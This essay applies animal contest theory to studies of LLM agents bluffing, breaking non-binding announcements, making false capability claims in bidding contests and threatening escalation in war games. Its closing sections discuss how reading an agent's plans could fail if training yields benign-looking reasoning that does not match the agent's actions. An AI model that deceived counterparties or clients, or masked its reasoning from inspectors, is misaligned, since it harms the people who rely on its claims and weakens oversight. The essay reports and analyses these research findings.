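In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent has little reason to mislead the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, the agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering an expensive meal, but all would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. The difference fits the economic theory of "cheap talk", which covers messages that are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such messages can be informative when the parties' interests are similar enough, and that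 reputation and repeated dealings can also make them credible.

Agents can break announcements without being deceptive in the biologists' sense. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones. Each earned an average of 2.99 per round, just below the 3.00 that agents earn when everyone orders cheaply. GPT-5.2 agents broke almost as many, but they all ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00 each. No agents in either group gained at the others' expense.

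False announcements did lead to exploitation when Shi and colleagues mixed models. A single Llama agent tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would too, and the others then ordered expensive ones. The Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, while they earned 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, while they earned 2.62. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though the Llama agent could see each time that the others had not ordered what they announced. An animal population that lost so much by heeding a signal should evolve to ignore it, but the experiment did not replace agents that did badly.

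Claude and GPT-5.2 agents playing together became more honest. In the first round, they broke about nine in ten of their announcements. By the fourth, they truthfully announced that they would order expensive meals. They were as selfish as before, but their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5.

The agents usually did what they had privately planned. In the games where they broke their announcements most often, they had already planned more than 90% of the breaches. But the agents had instructions to maximise their own outcome and answered separate questions about what they would do and what they would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Developers have also released newer models since these experiments, so the exact rates may be out of date.

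An earlier study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models will break a commitment without planning to deceive anyone. In single-round games, the researchers gave nine models an announcement and presented it as the models' own. The models departed from it in 56.6% of cases, and most of them usually did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Because the models had not chosen the announcements, the figure measures how readily they abandon a commitment, not how often they would bluff.

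*From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of repeated games, reports both kept promises and apparent deception. In one exchange, Gemini promised to cooperate, and both agents then did. In another, Claude proposed that both cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. Claude also once described mutual defection as cooperation, which looks more like confusion about the rules than deception.

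### Messages, bets and bids

Messages between agents can also be associated with less conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents from four models decided in each period whether to attack each other or do nothing. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful rival and worst by staying peaceful and being attacked. Without messages, 65% of the games ended in an attack. When agents could send each other non-binding messages, the share fell to 42.5%.

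Nearly all the attacks, with or without messages, came in the first period, before agents could read any messages. Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than the messages agents received, including any promises of peace. Perhaps an agent that knows it can send a reassuring message, or is about to send one, is less inclined to attack.

Studies of poker so far show more about how badly some models play than about how they bluff. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, measured 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs in two-player games. The model based its beliefs mostly on the cards and gave too little weight to its opponent's betting. Bluffs and honest shows of strength both have little effect on such a player. Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits* reports that, in another set of games,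 models rarely bluffed deliberately but often assumed that their opponents were bluffing.

By contrast, agents competing for contracts very often made misleading claims about their ability. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 50 bidding scenarios. Each bidder had private information about its own skills, costs and limits. Another model played the client and chose a winner based only on the bidders' statements. An auditor with access to the private information counted false claims.

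The bidders then reflected on a contest and rewrote their own instructions. When nobody had told them whether deception was allowed, their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of their statements containing deceptive claims rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. Both measures rose for all six models.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues does not show that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, although they call it one. Stability would mean that no rare alternative could do better once deception was common, but the bidders revised their instructions only once. Reflection may also have improved the bids in other ways. When the researchers told the bidders to revise their instructions towards honesty, Gemini won every contest, although the auditor still found false claims in its bids. The results do show that deception can increase quickly when agents copy what seems to win and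 the client cannot test their claims.

### Four predictions

The theory of animal contests suggests when bluffing should be common among AI agents, but none of these experiments was designed to test it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict among agents with different goals. The following predictions concern conflict and assume that agents meet often and change their behavior in response to results.

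Bluffing should become more common among AI agents when challenging a real threat does more harm. As with animals, greater harm raises the share of threats that must be bluffs before a challenge is worthwhile. If an AI agent negotiating for a company gains 10 by challenging a bluff and loses 10 by challenging a real threat, it should yield until half of all threats are bluffs. If the loss rises to 40, it should yield until 80% are. An experimenter could test this by raising the loss, keeping everything else the same and letting the agents adapt. The prediction would be wrong if threatened agents did not yield more often and false threats did not become more common.

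The players in Payne's games seldom backed down, even though defying a nuclear threat is extremely dangerous. This appears to contradict the prediction, but several of the scenarios also made retreat look disastrous. If the negotiating agent loses 6 whenever it yields, then defying a real threat leaves it only 4 worse off than yielding, while calling a bluff leaves it 16 better off. It should then yield only if fewer than 4 in 20 threats, or 20%, are bluffs. A fair test would have to keep the loss from yielding constant.

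Bluffing should become rarer when rivals can test threats at little risk or find out who has bluffed before. Testing a rival is probably not very dangerous for bullfrogs, and they seem to ignore the pitch of a rival's call. *How online misinformation works* (2025) notes that several species, including ground squirrels and vervet monkeys, ignore or ostracise individuals that often give unreliable signals. For AI agents, a shared record of exposed bluffs would itself be a low-risk test, because an agent could consult it without defying anyone.

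Some results from repeated games fit the prediction that agents bluff less when others can recognise them. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 agents had the same information about the past but broke at least 90% in every round. Shi and colleagues had no comparison group without memory, so recognition may not explain why Claude agents broke fewer announcements after the first round. Researchers could test this by running the same games with lasting names in one condition and new names every round in the other. The prediction would fail if agents bluffed just as often with lasting names.

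Fining agents for bluffs that rivals expose might reduce bluffing less than expected, because rivals may challenge less often, as in the hybrid equilibrium described earlier. Shi and colleagues propose testing penalties for broken announcements. Such tests would be more useful if they recorded how often agents challenge each other as well as how often they break their word.

Recognition also loses its effect when agents know they will not meet again. In one condition, Chupilkin told agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, and all 80 games ended in an attack. This suggests that agents behave worse when they have no future dealings to protect, as biologists expect of an animal that will not survive to another breeding season. It does not show that the agents bluffed more.

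AI agents with the most to lose should bluff most if they have no other way to protect what they have. Mantis shrimp threaten most readily just after moulting, when they cannot fight, and in the model of their behaviour, animals of medium strength do not threaten. The prediction would be wrong if AI agents of medium ability threatened as often as the weakest ones under the same conditions.

A test would have to separate what an agent stands to lose from its ability to carry out a threat. When GPT-5.2 was close to losing at a deadline, it ordered nuclear strikes as well as threatening them. Male fiddler crabs with weak claws may also fight hard to keep a burrow in the mating period. High stakes can therefore produce real resolve as well as bluffing. Bidding contests like those of Ying and colleagues would suit such a test, because the researchers set each bidder's actual capability.

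A false claim of commitment should work like any other bluff about resolve. An agent might tell its rival that it has irrevocably committed itself to retaliate. A rival that believes this should give way, since threatening back would be pointless. But an agent can make the same claim without having committed itself, just as an animal could fake the uncontrollable rage that Maynard Smith and Price discussed.

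Claims of commitment that nobody can verify should therefore lose much of their effect as false ones become common, while claims that rivals can verify should keep working. This prediction would be wrong if experienced agents kept treating the two alike even though they would do better to defy the unverified ones. In a loose parallel from Payne's games, Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, but opponents rated it highly credible only 21% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other two models, and it won only a third of its games. This evidence is weak because some scenarios also told the players that one of the leaders was unpredictable.

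### Copies and names

All of these predictions could fail if AI agents differ from animals in relevant ways. One difference is that a developer can run thousands of copies of the same agent. We might expect copies to be honest with each other, as genetically identical robots were. Bacteria showed a similar pattern in the selection experiment described in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, where the chemical signalling they use to coordinate broke down as the relatedness between them fell.

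Copying should make bluffing less likely only among agents with shared goals, because shared success matters more than being identical. Two copies may work for rival companies and gain nothing from each other's success. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn, and one had beaten the other by the seventh. Agents also don't have to be identical to signal honestly, since unrelated robots evolved useful signals when researchers selected whole colonies.

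Copies might also cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When models expected the other player's choices to match their own, they cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. Nobody has tested whether this result extends to threats, but if it does, an agent should be less inclined to bluff a copy when it expects the copy to bluff too and both would be worse off.

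A successful bluff could also spread much faster among AI agents than among animals, because a developer can update every copy at once, while a mutation takes many generations to become common. Rivals that learn to recognise the bluff can spread their countermeasure just as quickly. The share of signals that are bluffs might then swing widely instead of settling.

Agents that can change their names have more reason to bluff, because rivals' memories do not deter an agent that takes a new name each time it is caught. A mandrill in a stable group cannot easily start again as a stranger. Rivals could respond by distrusting all newcomers, but this would also hurt honest ones. How much reputation matters among AI agents will depend on whether someone ties each name to a particular operator.

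### Losing without being hurt

Other things being equal, bluffing should be more common among AI agents than among animals, because an agent may have nothing to lose when a rival calls its bluff. A mantis shrimp may die if it loses a fight, whereas a program that loses a negotiation can start another one immediately.

But the rival may have nothing to fear either. If it gains 10 by calling a bluff and loses only 1 by defying a real threat, it should stop yielding once more than 1 in 11 threats, about 9%, are bluffs. Agents could then bluff often but rarely succeed, and rivals would ignore true threats as well as false ones. Payne's players may have been so unwilling to retreat partly because they faced no real harm, although his experiment did not test this.

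When an AI agent's threat fails, someone else often bears the loss. If an agent trades with its owner's money, for example, a failed threat can be expensive for the owner without harming the agent. The owner's losses deter the agent only to the extent that its training or instructions tie its choices to them. An agent rewarded for successful threats but not penalized for failed ones would bluff more than its owner would want.

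### Reading an agent's plans

People or other programs can sometimes read an agent's code, instructions or written reasoning, whereas a crayfish cannot look inside a rival's claw. Such inspection should make bluffing less likely if it is reliable and the rival learns the result before having to respond. In many of the repeated games, reading the agents' private plans would have revealed in advance most of the announcements they later broke.

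Plans were a much poorer guide in other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, at least one agent must make a sacrifice or everyone suffers. When GPT-5.2 agents broke their word in this game, only 4.5% of the breaches appeared in their plans. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the choice.

Inspection may become less informative once agents' success depends on the results. The robots evolved to hide the food's location once others used their lights to find it. Similarly, if agents do better when their written plans look peaceful, training could produce peaceful-looking plans without changing what the agents do. The robot experiments showed this effect with lights, and extending it to written reasoning is an inference.

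Rivals may also refuse to be inspected. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that some proposed forms of conditional commitment require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. A company has good reason not to show a competitor how its negotiating agent works. A refusal therefore wouldn't prove that an agent is bluffing, since agents whose threats are real would have the same reason to refuse.

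### Training in place of natural selection

An animal's threats evolved because they helped its ancestors reproduce. A language model first learns from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust it by rewarding the behaviour they want. Developers can reward honesty even in contests that honest agents lose, whereas natural selection would tend to remove a strategy that lost every time. Payne suspects that this kind of training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, although he could not test this.

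AI agents may bluff much less than the animal theory predicts. They may also bluff when it brings no advantage, because they learned from human writing in which people make threats and break promises. In either case, how often a newly trained model bluffs may not reflect how well bluffing works against other agents.

The theory should be more relevant when developers or users keep the agents that win and discard the rest, or when agents revise their own strategies after each contest, as the bidders did. Rewarding individual success would then make bluffing more likely. The robot experiments suggest rewarding the whole group's success instead. But this is possible only when one developer or operator controls the whole group, and rival companies will usually reward their agents for beating each other.
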